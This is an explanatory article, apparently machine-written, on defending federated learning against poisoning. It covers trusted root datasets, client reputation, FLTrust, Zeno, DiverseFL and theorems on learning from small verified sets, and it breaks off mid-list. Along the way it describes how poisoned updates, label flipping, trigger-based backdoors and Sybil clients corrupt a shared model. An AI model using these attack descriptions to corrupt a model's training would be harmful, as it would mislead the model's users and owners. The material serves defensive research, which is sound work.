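# Trusted reference data and client reputation as defences against poisoning in federated learning

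## Federated learning, poisoning and what a trust anchor replaces

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. Each phone, hospital or bank trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, to a central server that combines them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the method at Google for use on phones, because the photographs and messages on them are often too private or too bulky to upload. Google has since trained features of its Gboard keyboard this way, and Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, also list production systems at Apple and Meta. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, mention uses by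 organisations, including credit-risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank and MELLODDY, a drug-discovery project with more than ten pharmaceutical companies.

The privacy of federated learning weakens its security, because a server that never receives the data cannot check that a participant's contribution comes from honest training on real records. One family of defences judges each contribution against something the server already trusts, either a small dataset of its own or a record of each participant's conduct.

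### One round of training

The participants are called clients. A round begins when the server picks some of them and sends them the current model. Each client trains that model further on its own data and subtracts the old parameters from the new ones. The difference is the client's update. It is a list of numbers, one per parameter, so it can be treated as a vector, with a direction (which parameters to raise and which to lower) and a length (by how much). The server then combines the updates into a single change by some formula, the aggregation rule, applies that change to the shared model, and starts again. The original rule, Federated Averaging, is a weighted mean:

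g = (n₁g₁ + n₂g₂ + … + nₖgₖ) / N

Here gᵢ is the update from client i, nᵢ is the number of training examples that client holds, and N is the total number of examples across all k clients. For phones, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives typical figures of 50 to 5,000 devices per round, 500 to 10,000 rounds, and one to ten days of training.

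A mean offers no protection against one extreme value. For example, a model has two parameters and is trained by three clients with equal amounts of data. Two honest clients send (1, 2) and (3, 2), which average to (2, 2). The third client is malicious and wants the model to move by (−10, −10), so it sends (−34, −34). The three vectors add up to (−30, −30), so their mean is exactly the attacker's target. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that under any weighted sum with non-zero weights, a single malicious client that knows the other updates can force whatever result it likes. Weighting clients by the size of their datasets therefore does not help. The attacker can also get close to its target without knowing the other updates. If the honest clients had sent (0, 1) and (2, 3), the same malicious message would still have moved the model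 by about (−10.7, −10).

### Kinds of poisoning

Poisoning means corrupting a model by manipulating its training data or the updates computed from that data. An attacker who poisons data alters the examples on a client and lets the ordinary training program run. Label flipping, for instance, changes the labels on images but not the images themselves. An attacker who poisons updates writes the update vector directly, as in the example above. Much of the literature calls such a client "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing for a component that may send anything.

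Any poisoned dataset produces some poisoned update, so a defence that withstands arbitrary updates also covers poisoned data. It is less clear how much weaker an attacker is when limited to poisoning data. Avent and colleagues conjectured that poisoning updates is provably stronger. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, then proved that the two can do equal harm if the error function is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima), each user keeps a personalised model alongside the shared one, and the attack settles down over time. The proof generally does not cover deep neural networks, except where training adjusts only the last layer. Farhadkhani and colleagues also note that poisoned data are harder to expose than poisoned updates, because the client can hand over its entire dataset and prove that it followed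 the procedure.

Attackers also have different goals. An untargeted attack aims to make the model wrong on many inputs. A backdoor makes the model give a chosen output when a trigger is present and behave normally otherwise. In an example from Avent and colleagues, the attacker adds a small visual mark to training images of green cars and labels them "bird", and the model then classifies any green car with that mark as a bird. The 2018 paper *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* focused on "semantic" backdoors, which work on unaltered images, so green paint alone might be enough to trigger one.

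An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy, but a successful backdoor barely changes it. Experimenters therefore also report the attack success rate, the share of targeted inputs on which the poisoned model gives the attacker's chosen output. Backdoors may also need few malicious clients. Avent and colleagues cite an experiment by Bhagoji and others in which control of 10% of the devices was enough to plant one, despite anomaly detectors at the server. Some attacks combine the methods by having the client train on examples containing the trigger, then multiply the resulting update by a large factor so that averaging does not dilute it.

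### Honest clients that look like attackers

Honest updates often differ from each other because clients' data are uneven, or non-IID ("not independent and identically distributed"). This makes it harder to screen out poisoned updates by looking for odd ones. Kangaroos, for example, appear almost only in photographs from Australia or zoos. Some emoji are popular with one demographic group and unknown in another. Only some regions have snow-covered parked cars in winter, and two people may label the same sentence differently. Most of these examples come from Avent and colleagues, who add that clients can hold vastly different amounts of data.

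Clients with different data send different updates. A client whose photographs are mostly of a rare class will push the model in a direction few others do, and so will an attacker. *FL-CLEANER* (2025) notes that uneven data makes it harder to tell attackers from natural outliers. Sometimes there is also no agreed right answer. Farhadkhani and colleagues give the example of hate-speech moderation, where honest users disagree about which words are abusive, and argue that discarding outliers there amounts to ignoring the views of minorities.

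### The honest-majority premise

The standard remedy for oversized updates is to replace the mean with a statistic that extreme values cannot shift far. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter separately; in the three-client example it returns (1, 2), and the attack fails. The trimmed mean drops a fixed fraction of the largest and smallest values before averaging; Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed it together with the median in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, selects the one update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours. The median is the clearest example of why such rules work, because it stays within the range of the honest values as long as malicious clients supply fewer than half of all values. All three rules depend on the honest-majority premise, the assumption that malicious clients stay below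 a known fraction, usually under one half.

When half the clients are malicious, no statistic computed from the clients' messages alone is a reliable defence. Suppose that 50 clients report that a parameter should be −1 and another 50 report +1. The right answer is the honest group's value, but the server receives the same hundred messages whichever group is honest. Any rule must therefore give the same answer in both cases, and that answer is wrong in at least one of them. Only information from outside the messages can show which group is honest. Farhadkhani and colleagues state the general result for their setting, which is that no algorithm withstands a malicious share of one half or more.

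They also show that uneven data limit the accuracy an algorithm can guarantee below that threshold. With F malicious clients among N, no algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than F/(N − F) times the largest disagreement between honest clients. For 20 attackers among 100 clients, that bound is a quarter of the disagreement. The bound is zero when all honest clients agree and grows as they diverge.

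Robust aggregation rules can reduce accuracy even with no attacker present. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained a model on handwritten digits split unevenly among 20 honest clients, with some digits much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for Krum and 80.4% for the median, because models trained with the latter two rules in effect learned only the common digits. In a second test, 5 of 25 clients were malicious and copied the updates of one honest client. Accuracy on uneven data fell to 37% under Krum and 64% under the median, against 93% for plain averaging. No filter can single out the copies, since each is identical to an honest update.

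Majority-based rules can still work on uneven data. A rule that shortens any update too far from a running estimate kept 91.5% accuracy in the copying test, and Karimireddy and colleagues proved that averaging updates in small random groups before applying Krum or the median makes these rules robust again. But their guarantees still require the malicious clients to be a minority.

Whether malicious clients are a minority depends largely on how easy it is to join. In a Sybil attack, one attacker enrols many fake clients, and a server that cannot inspect their data has trouble noticing. To show how easily fake accounts can be created, Farhadkhani and colleagues cite Facebook's report that it removed around 6 billion of them in 2019. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) identifies the assumption of a malicious minority as a key limitation of relying on aggregation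 rules alone.

### The trust anchor and its two forms

In the example of the two camps of 50, a server that held a few data points it knew to be correct could compute its own update, find that it points towards +1, and favour that camp whatever its size. Cao and colleagues traced the failures of earlier defences to the lack of such a "root of trust", without which every client might be malicious as far as the server can tell. A trust anchor is whatever a defence treats as trustworthy without checking and uses to judge everything else. A defence with an anchor relies on an assumption about the anchor instead of one about how many clients are honest.

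The anchor may be a root dataset, a small dataset held by the server and assumed clean. Some papers call it a validation, auxiliary or base set. FLTrust, the method of Cao and colleagues, gives each update a trust score, a weight for that round computed from the update's agreement with the root dataset. With such an anchor, the method in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the honest-majority premise to require only two honest participants, the server and one client.

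The other form is a reputation score, a number kept for each client and updated every round based on that client's past behaviour. Some defences use both forms.

A root dataset has to be clean and representative. If it contains poisoned examples, the server's own update points partly in the direction the attacker wants, and malicious updates gain weight because they agree with it. If it lacks a class of data, updates from honest clients who hold that class look suspicious. This is the kangaroo problem again, except that clients are now compared with the server's dataset instead of the majority. A dataset can meet either requirement without meeting the other. Cao and colleagues found that FLTrust works well as long as the root data do not differ too much from the clients' data overall.

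That condition is in tension with the reasons for using federated learning. McMahan and colleagues wrote that it is ideal when data on phones are distinctly better for training than the substitutes available in a data centre. People write chat messages differently from Wikipedia articles, for example, and their phone photos differ from typical Flickr pictures. A representative root dataset therefore tends to be hardest to assemble for the tasks that gain most from federated learning.

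Reputation depends on a different assumption, that past conduct predicts future conduct. A client can defeat it with an on-off attack, behaving honestly to earn a good score, attacking, then behaving honestly again. An outsider can also take over a client that already has a high score. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) allows for an attacker who controls a different set of machines in every round, in which case a clean record is no evidence about the next update. Karimireddy and colleagues assume that the malicious set never changes. A reputation score also requires a way to judge each update. If updates are judged by their agreement with those of other clients, the score still depends on an honest majority. If they are judged against a root dataset, the score inherits any fault in the data.

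### Known organisations and anonymous phones

Which trust anchor is available depends on who the clients are. Avent and colleagues distinguish "cross-silo" learning, among 2 to 100 organisations, from "cross-device" learning, on up to ten billion phones or other devices. Members of a consortium are identifiable and typically take part in every round, so the server can build up a reputation score for each one. In the cross-device setting, the server typically has no client identifiers and each device will probably take part only once in a given task, so a score revised every round is of little use.

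Root datasets raise different problems in the two settings. The members of a consortium could vet a shared sample together or, as Kritharakis and colleagues mention, let one trusted member act as server with its own data. But the confidentiality rules that stopped them pooling their records may also limit what they can put into a sample, and a single hospital's images reflect the patients of its region. A phone company can collect examples by hand or take them from public sources, but these may not closely resemble what its users type and photograph.

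Secure aggregation is a further obstacle in phone systems. It is a cryptographic protocol under which the server can recover only the sum of many clients' updates. Daly and colleagues report that Google uses it to train Gboard language models and text selection on Android. Unless the protocol is extended to allow it, the server cannot compare any one client's update with a root dataset or record how that client behaved.

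## How a server judges updates against its own clean data

A server that can read clients' updates separately can check each one against a root dataset before using it. It can apply the update to the model and test whether the model does better on the root data, or it can train on the root data and compare the resulting update with the client's. These methods catch different attacks and differ in how they treat an honest client whose data are very different from the server's.

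### Tests of loss

The idea of testing a contribution by its effect predates federated learning. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, how an attacker could make SpamBayes, a filter that learned from its users' mail, unusable. The attacker sends messages full of ordinary words, which enter the training data as spam, and the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam. When such messages made up 1% of the training mail, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages.

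Reject On Negative Impact trains a spam filter on 20 messages, trains it again on the same 20 plus the message under test, and counts how many of 50 validation messages each version gets wrong. It averages the difference over five random draws and discards the tested message if adding it clearly harms the filter. In a preliminary trial, each attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages recognised correctly by at least 6.8 on average, and no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between those figures rejected every attack message and no others.

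Reject On Negative Impact failed against a narrower attack, in which the attacker guesses the words of one future email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and sends spam that contains them. Training on that spam barely changes the validation results, because the targeted email is not among the validation messages. Loss tests in federated learning have the same weakness against backdoors, because a clean root dataset contains no examples with the trigger. The defence also lacked trusted reference data, because Nelson and colleagues drew the validation messages from the same pool of mail that an attacker might have contaminated.

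*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) adapted the method to client updates and gave the server a separate root dataset. For each client, the server uses its usual aggregation rule to compute the new shared model once with that client's update and once without it. It then tests both models on the root data, and the difference between their results is the client's impact. One version uses the error rate, and another uses the loss, a continuous measure of how far the model's predictions are from the right answers. The server removes the c clients with the most harmful impact and aggregates the remaining updates. It has to know c, an upper limit on the number of malicious clients, in advance.

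The paper tested both versions on a simple classifier of handwritten digits, with 100 root examples and 20 malicious clients among 100. An attack designed for the trimmed mean raised that rule's error from 12% to 23%. Rejection by loss brought the error back to 12%, but rejection by error rate only brought it to 21%, probably because an error rate measured on 100 examples moves in steps of one percentage point and a single client in a hundred rarely shifts the model enough to change a classification, while the loss also reflects smaller shifts.

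Neither version did well against an attack designed for Krum. The attack raised Krum's error from 14% to 72%, and the error was still 58% after rejection by loss. Removing every client that either version flagged left it at 48%. Leaving out one client at a time is a weak test for a rule that selects a single update, because if several malicious clients send near-copies of each other, Krum can pick another copy. Rejection sometimes increased the error. Under the trimmed-mean attack, rejection by error rate raised the median rule's error from 19% to 25%, probably because it removed honest clients. The paper also warns that both versions slow the model's adaptation to new data, since a client with new data can look harmful.

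Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno*, dropped the with-and-without comparison and scored each update by itself:

score(u) = L(w) − L(w − γu) − ρ‖u‖²

Here w is the current set of parameters, and L is the loss on a few root examples. Clients in Zeno send a gradient, u, which points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so the server multiplies it by a step size, γ, and subtracts the result from w. The first two terms together give the estimated fall in loss. The third term penalises large gradients, where ‖u‖ is the length of u and ρ is a small constant.

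For example, suppose a model has a single parameter w, now at 0, and its loss is (w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. With γ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, an update that moves w to 0.5 cuts the loss from 1 to 0.25 and scores 0.75 − 0.025 = 0.725. An update that moves w to 2 leaves the loss unchanged and scores −0.4, and one that moves w to −1 raises the loss to 4 and scores −3.1. The score penalizes large updates because a small update does little damage even if it is malicious, and honest updates can easily cancel it. But a large ρ makes the score less sensitive to the loss, which raises the risk of accepting harmful updates.

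The server ranks all updates by score, drops the lowest b and averages the others. The number b must be at least as large as the number of malicious clients, who may be a majority. Suppose 12 of 20 clients are malicious and b is 12. The server then keeps eight updates, as many as there are honest clients, so every update it keeps must score at least as well as the worst honest one. A malicious update can still get through, but only if it scores as well on the root data as some honest update. Zeno therefore needs only one honest client, provided b is set correctly.

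Zeno draws its root examples after the updates arrive, so that an attacker cannot tailor an update to them. The experiments used only four examples per round, but the theory requires the loss on the root data to be an unbiased estimate of the loss on the whole training distribution. To cover clients with different data, Xie and colleagues assume that the server holds the entire training set. This is true in volunteer computing, where a coordinator hands out portions of its own data, but not in federated learning.

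### From loss to direction

Ranking requires a batch of updates, but in asynchronous training the server changes the model as soon as any client responds, so it has nothing to compare an update with. One malicious client can also send many updates in a row. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta's *Zeno++* (2019) replaces the ranking with a fixed threshold. It does not use the sender's identity, so it also works with anonymous clients.

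Computing the loss for every incoming update is expensive, so Zeno++ estimates it. The server computes a gradient v on its root data, rescales the client's gradient g to the same length, and accepts it if

γ⟨v, g⟩ − ρ‖g‖² ≥ −γε

where ⟨v, g⟩ is the dot product of the two vectors and ε is a small tolerance. The first term is a standard linear approximation to the fall in loss. Because g and v now have the same length, dividing by γ‖v‖² leaves a condition on the angle θ between them:

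cos θ ≥ ρ/γ − ε/‖v‖²

This replaces the loss test with a test of direction. It takes little compute, because the server can reuse v for several incoming updates and refresh it when idle. Xie and colleagues suggest that the root data could come from a trusted third party, or from a group of trusted clients who upload some of their own data with noise added for privacy.

### FLTrust

FLTrust also compares directions, but it gives each update a weight instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. Cao and colleagues designed it for ordinary synchronous rounds, and it does not need to know how many clients are malicious. Each round has five steps:

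1. The server sends the current model to the clients. It also trains the model on its own root dataset, with the same number of training steps and the same step size that the clients use. The resulting change is the server's update, g₀.
2. For each client's update gᵢ, the server computes the cosine of the angle between gᵢ and g₀, which is cᵢ = ⟨gᵢ, g₀⟩ / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖g₀‖). The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.
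3. The trust score is this cosine, or zero if the cosine is negative: TSᵢ = max(0, cᵢ).
4. The server rescales every client's update to the length of its own: ḡᵢ = gᵢ × ‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖.
5. It takes the average of the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score, g = (TS₁ḡ₁ + … + TSₙḡₙ) / (TS₁ + … + TSₙ), and adds this to the model after multiplying it by a learning rate.

Suppose that the model has two parameters, that g₀ is (1, 0), and that three clients send (0.8, 0.6), (−3, 0) and (2, 9.8).

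| Client's update | Length | Cosine with g₀ | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| (−3, 0) | 3 | −1 | 0 | (−1, 0) |
| (2, 9.8) | about 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 | (0.2, 0.98) |

The trust scores add up to 1, so the result is 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.2 × (0.2, 0.98), or about (0.68, 0.68). A plain average of the three original updates would be about (−0.07, 3.47), which moves the first parameter slightly backwards and the second very far forwards.

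The example also shows why negative cosines have to be set to zero. Otherwise the three weights would be 0.8, −1 and 0.2, which add up to almost zero, and dividing by their sum would produce an enormous, meaningless update. Rescaling removes the advantage an attacker gains by sending a very long update, as in the three-client example of the previous section. It also lengthens short updates, which Cao and colleagues defend by arguing that short updates are more likely to come from honest clients, so lengthening them dilutes the malicious ones.

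The formula limits the damage because the combined update can never be longer than g₀ and, as long as any client has a positive trust score, always has a positive component in the direction of g₀. But an attacker still has considerable freedom to move the update at right angles to g₀. Suppose one honest client sends (0.8, 0.6) and 20 malicious clients send (0.2, −0.98). Each malicious update has a trust score of only 0.2, but together they hold five sixths of the weight, and the result is about (0.30, −0.72). The first parameter still moves the right way, but less than half as far as the honest update alone would move it, and the second moves the wrong way. Cao and colleagues prove a bound on the error for any number of malicious clients, but they assume that the root data and all client data come from the same distribution.

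The third client in the worked example might be malicious, or it might be an honest client whose photographs show mostly snow-covered cars. Either way, FLTrust cuts its update to a tenth of its length and gives it a fifth of the weight. A client whose update is more than 90° from g₀ has no influence, even if it is honest.

To avoid weakening such clients further, FLTrust leaves the server's own update, g₀, out of the average and uses it only to judge the clients' updates. If g₀ were included, it would have a trust score of 1, since it agrees perfectly with itself. In the worked example, that would change the result from (0.68, 0.68) to (0.84, 0.34), so the second parameter, about which the root data contain no information, would move only half as far. Cao and colleagues point out that the root dataset is small and may differ from the clients' data, so an update computed from it should not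 get the highest possible weight and reduce honest clients' influence.

Cao and colleagues expect about 100 examples to be enough and suggest paying people to label them. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) takes its reference direction from a root dataset, as FLTrust does, and uses it to modify each client's update before combining the updates. It suggests building the root dataset from relevant samples already on the server, records that the institution owns, or a small set that people contribute with explicit consent and someone checks by hand.

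A server can also compare a client's update with its own by distance instead of cosine. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule called Balance, which accepts an update if its distance from the server's is below a limit, and averages the accepted updates equally. The limit is proportional to the length of the server's update and tightens as training goes on. This test covers both direction and length, but a client with unusual data may pass it early in training and fail it later.

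Yue and colleagues use the loss to choose between aggregation rules instead of clients. Each round, the server runs several rules on the same updates and adopts the result with the lowest loss on a reference dataset. In tests with 30 clients and 100 reference examples, each single rule failed severely under some attack, but this method avoided those failures. It can do no better than the best rule on its list, and in at least one test a combination of rules without reference data did better. Yue and colleagues suspect that the method overfitted to the 100 reference examples, which the server used repeatedly.

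### A sample from each client

A single root dataset gives the server one reference direction for everybody. Prakash, Hashemi and colleagues (2020), in *Secure and Fault Tolerant Decentralized Learning*, give each client its own. In their method, DiverseFL, every client hands over a small sample of its data once, before training starts. The sample is 1% to 3% of the client's records, drawn at random, with each label in the same proportion as in the full dataset. In each round the server side trains on that sample to get a "guiding update" for the client, and applies two tests:

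- The dot product of the client's update and its guiding update must be positive, so the two must be less than a right angle apart.
- The client's update must be between half and twice as long as the guiding update.

The server drops an update that fails either test and averages the others. If a client has only kangaroo photographs, its update now has to match one computed from kangaroo photographs. If the client that sent (2, 9.8) in the FLTrust example had a guiding update of (1.8, 9), DiverseFL would accept its update in full.

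Prakash and colleagues ran a test with 23 clients, each holding only one or two kinds of handwritten digit. Among the clients they plotted, the dot product was positive in all 1,000 rounds for the normal ones and in at most three rounds for each of the three faulty ones, which trained on wrong labels. DiverseFL also does not need an honest majority. In a test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, 17 of the 23 clients sent random noise, and DiverseFL reached 28.5% accuracy. An ideal server that knew which clients were faulty reached the same accuracy, so the low figure reflects how little data the six remaining clients had.

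DiverseFL's drawback is that raw records leave the client. They go to a secure enclave, a section of the server's processor that encrypts its memory so that even the server's administrator cannot read it. Clients can verify which program the enclave runs before they send anything. The enclave also receives the updates and releases only the new model, which avoids the conflict between secure aggregation and inspecting individual clients' updates. Prakash and colleagues do not address attacks that extract secrets from a processor's power use or electromagnetic leaks. They estimate that one enclave could serve up to 316 clients with 1% samples, and between 38 and 105 with 3% samples.

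A more serious limitation of DiverseFL as a defence against poisoning is that nobody vets the samples. Prakash and colleagues assume clients are "honest-but-faulty", such as accredited hospitals that follow the protocol but have unreliable computers. A malicious client could poison its dataset before drawing the sample, so that its guiding update would be poisoned in the same way as its real update and the two would match. Someone would have to inspect the samples to prevent this, but the enclave is designed to stop anyone from seeing them. DiverseFL can therefore catch a client that breaks down or turns malicious after handing over a clean sample, but not one that is malicious from the start.

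### Synthetic root data

Several recent papers argue that a server cannot collect a representative root dataset because it does not know what the clients' data look like. They propose that the server generate the dataset instead. How much this helps depends on what the server uses to generate it.

*GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) expands a small real sample with synthetic data. In its experiments, the server holds 1% of the original training data and generates synthetic records equal to another 4%. The data are tables with one row per person. The generator converts each column to ranks and maps the ranks onto a bell curve. It then measures how the columns vary together, draws new rows with the same pattern, and reverses the conversion. The synthetic rows preserve the range of each column and the correlations between columns. The server must still rely on the 1% of real data, because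 the synthetic rows cannot add an occupation or age group that the real sample lacks, and a poisoned sample would produce poisoned synthetic rows.

GuardFed also tests for something that a comparison of directions can miss. Its attackers try to make the model treat two groups of people differently, for example by swapping the recorded race or sex in their training data. The server computes a cosine as in FLTrust, with negative values set to zero, and multiplies it by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes less fair on the synthetic data:

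trust score = max(0, cosine) × e^(−τ × unfairness)

Unfairness is the gap between two groups in the share of actual positives that the client's model identifies, and τ sets how heavily it counts. The server measures unfairness because a root dataset protects only the properties measured on it. It gives equal weight to clients above a threshold and ignores the others. Li and colleagues tested GuardFed and FLTrust on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. With evenly distributed client data, the attack raised the gap under FLTrust from 0.10 to 0.20 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Under GuardFed, the gap was 0.004.

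*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes SafeFL, in which the server generates its own dataset instead of using collected data. The server saves the shared models from the first 25 or 30 rounds, then searches for 100 artificial examples on which a model would learn roughly what the shared model learned over those rounds. It picks a saved model, trains it on the artificial examples for 15 steps, and compares the result with the model saved 15 rounds later. It then adjusts the examples to reduce the difference, and repeats this process thousands of times. The examples don't have to resemble real data, as long as honest and malicious models have different losses on them.

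SafeFL then applies a loss test. One variant drops every client whose loss is above the median, so it rejects about half the clients even when nobody is attacking. The other clusters the losses and keeps the largest cluster. With 30% of clients malicious, the clustering variant classified every client correctly under each of three attacks on CIFAR-10. FLTrust classified 75% to 85% correctly, counting a client as honest if its update pointed broadly the same way as the server's.

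However, the saved models come from the first rounds, when the server sorts the clients' models into clusters and uses only the largest, because Dou and colleagues assume that most clients are honest. The method therefore still depends on the honest-majority assumption that a root dataset was supposed to replace. Because the server builds the dataset only once, if malicious clients formed the largest cluster in those early rounds, the server would judge every client against a dataset derived from the attackers' models for the rest of training.

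*Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* uses server data that do not depend on the clients, either synthetic or from another source. These data will probably be scarce and distributed differently from the clients' data, and some may be mislabelled. In a handwritten letter recognition task, for example, many classes in the clients' data include both capitals and small letters, but the server's synthetic examples show only one of the two. The method combines filters based on angle and on loss with some training on the server's own data. FLTrust omits that last step because it could give a small dataset too much influence.

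*Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues, 2025) presents FoundationFL, which generates synthetic updates instead of synthetic data. The server builds two extreme vectors from the highest and lowest values that any client sent for each parameter. It measures each update's distance to the nearer of these vectors and picks the update with the largest distance. It then adds copies of that update to the clients' updates, by default half as many copies as there are clients, and takes the median or trimmed mean of the whole set. The copies make the set more uniform, so malicious updates are harder to mistake for normal differences between honest clients.

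FoundationFL has no trust anchor. Its synthetic updates are copies of a client's own message, and Fang and colleagues assume that most clients are honest. If two equally large groups of clients reported opposite values, the server would have no more information for choosing between them than it would under any other majority-based rule. Adding copies can also increase the attackers' influence. With 100 clients and 50 copies, 20 malicious clients supply 13% of the values if the copied update is honest, but 47% if it is malicious. With 30 malicious clients, copying a malicious update raises their share to 53%, enough to control the median.

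The paper's tests show that selecting an update is not reliable by itself. When the server used only the selected update and skipped the median or trimmed mean, the model's error rose from 8% without an attack to 91% under two of the attacks. The full method worked well in the same experiments, with 20% of clients malicious, so the older majority-based rules provide much of its protection. The paper's convergence proof assumes that the server generates the synthetic updates from clean data with the same distribution as the clients' data, but the method that Fang and colleagues tested uses no such data.

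## What has been proved about learning from a small trusted set

Defences with a trust anchor have gaps between proof and practice, just as FoundationFL does without one. Theorems support the general idea behind these defences, giving the exact conditions under which a few trusted examples can make up for the lack of an honest majority. But the theorems for FLTrust and Zeno are weaker than they look, and both have faults in their proofs.

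### Short lists and verified points

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) studied a general form of the problem in *Learning from Untrusted Data*. A learner wants to estimate some property of a distribution, such as its mean, from many data points. A fraction α of the points are genuine, meaning they are drawn independently from that distribution, and an adversary may have chosen all the others. In federated learning, the points would be the updates that clients send in one round.

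If α is one half or less, no learner can always give the right answer, for the same reason that a server cannot choose between two groups of 50 clients. But the learner can still narrow the possibilities. If a tenth of the points are genuine, the adversary can build at most nine false clusters of the same size. Charikar and colleagues call a problem list-decodable if an efficient algorithm can return a short list of answers, at least one of which is accurate to within a stated error. Fake points close to the genuine ones barely shift the estimate, and fake points far away form a separate cluster with its own entry on the list. For the mean, the best entry has an error of about σ/√α, where σ limits how widely the genuine data spread in any direction. With 1% genuine data, the error is about 10σ, regardless of the number of dimensions.

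The semi-verified model adds a few verified points, which are known to come from the genuine distribution. The learner uses them to choose from the list, and Charikar and colleagues note that about log(m) verified points should be enough to choose among m candidates. Suppose that each verified point rules out any given wrong candidate with probability one half, and never rules out the right one. Ten points then leave about one wrong candidate out of 1,000, and 17 points leave none with a probability above 99%. A list of a million candidates needs only 27 points for the same probability, because each extra point halves the number of wrong candidates expected to remain. Real data are noisier and can also count against the right candidate. But the chance that a whole sample favours a wrong candidate still falls exponentially as the sample grows, so the number of points needed grows with the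 logarithm of the list's length.

The two models are closely related, because a method that works with k verified points can also be used to produce a list. The learner picks about (1/α)ᵏ random groups of k points from the untrusted data, treats each group as verified, and adds each answer to the list. At least one group is likely to be entirely genuine. If a tenth of the data is genuine and k = 3, the list has about 1,000 entries.

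Verified points must be correct and come from the genuine distribution, so a root dataset qualifies only if it is both clean and representative. Suppose the honest updates average 4, an attacker's cluster averages 1, and the server's root data come from a different population and give an average of 2. The server will choose the attacker's cluster, because 2 is closer to 1 than to 4, even if every root example has the right label. Collecting more examples from the same source will only make this error more certain.

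### How small the honest share can be

A learner can succeed with very few good evaluators if each evaluator rates several items. In *A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017), the learner must find the true yes-or-no values of a set of items. Each evaluator rates r randomly chosen items, and a fraction α of the evaluators are good. The learner is also given the true values of some random items. If good evaluators make no mistakes, the learner can recover nearly all the values as long as α is above 1/2ʳ. When each evaluator rates ten items, slightly more than one good evaluator in 1,024 is enough.

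The case of two items shows why. There are four possible pairs of answers, so if more than a quarter of the evaluators are good, the true pair makes up more than a quarter of the answers. Some other pair must then make up less than a quarter, and the learner can safely rule it out. Doing this for every two items leaves only a few families of possible solutions, and the known values pick out the right one. If exactly a quarter of the evaluators are good, the bad ones can make all four pairs equally common, and the data contain no information about which pair is true. Mistakes by good evaluators raise the threshold. If good evaluators get 10% of answers wrong and each evaluator judges ten items, about one evaluator in 357 must be good.

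This result requires on the order of nʳ evaluators, which is 10²⁰ for 100 items and ten ratings per evaluator. The number of known values required does not grow with n, but for ten ratings per evaluator and a 10% error in the result, the formula for the fast algorithm gives more than ten million, before constant factors. Meister and Valiant also show that a few hundred known values would be enough in principle, again before constant factors, but that method appears to need about nʳ steps of computation.

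The learner needs far fewer trusted answers if it can choose its questions. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) studies learning from examples labelled by a crowd of workers, most of whom may be malicious. The learner can also put a few questions to an expert who is always right. Suppose 80% of the workers are malicious and the others make mistakes 1% of the time. A wrong answer can then get at most 80.2% of the votes, so any answer with more support than that must be correct. When no answer has that much support, the learner asks the expert and removes the workers who were wrong. Malicious workers therefore have to answer correctly to avoid being exposed. The number of questions to the expert depends on the share of good workers but not on the size of the learning task.

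The algorithm relies on showing the same example to many workers, which a federated server cannot do with clients' private data. The good workers' error rate must also be below a sixteenth of their share of the crowd, or 1.25% if they make up a fifth of it.

Until recently, list-decoding had limited accuracy, and more verified points could not improve it because the learner could do no better than the best entry on the list. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, showed that a longer list can reach any accuracy when the genuine data follow a bell curve of known width in every direction. If that width is 1 and a fraction α of the data is genuine, getting within ε of the mean takes a list of about exp(log²(1/α)/ε²) entries, and no method can do it with substantially fewer. Choosing among them takes about log²(1/α)/ε⁴ verified points. With a quarter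 of the data genuine and ε = 0.5, that is about 2,200 candidates and 31 verified points, ignoring constant factors. Averaging verified points alone would take about 400,000 of them to reach the same accuracy in 100,000 dimensions.

However, the untrusted dataset has to be larger than the exponential of the list's length, here e²²⁰⁰, so the result only shows what is possible in principle. Chen and colleagues also report that the best achievable error for semi-verified learning in general is still an open question.

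### FLTrust's theorem

FLTrust weights each client's update by its agreement with an update computed from the root dataset. Cao and colleagues present a theorem that bounds its error for any number of malicious clients, under these assumptions:

- The expected loss is strongly convex, which means that it is shaped like a bowl whose curvature is at least some positive number μ everywhere. The curvature also has an upper limit, λ.
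- Clients and server take one training step per round.
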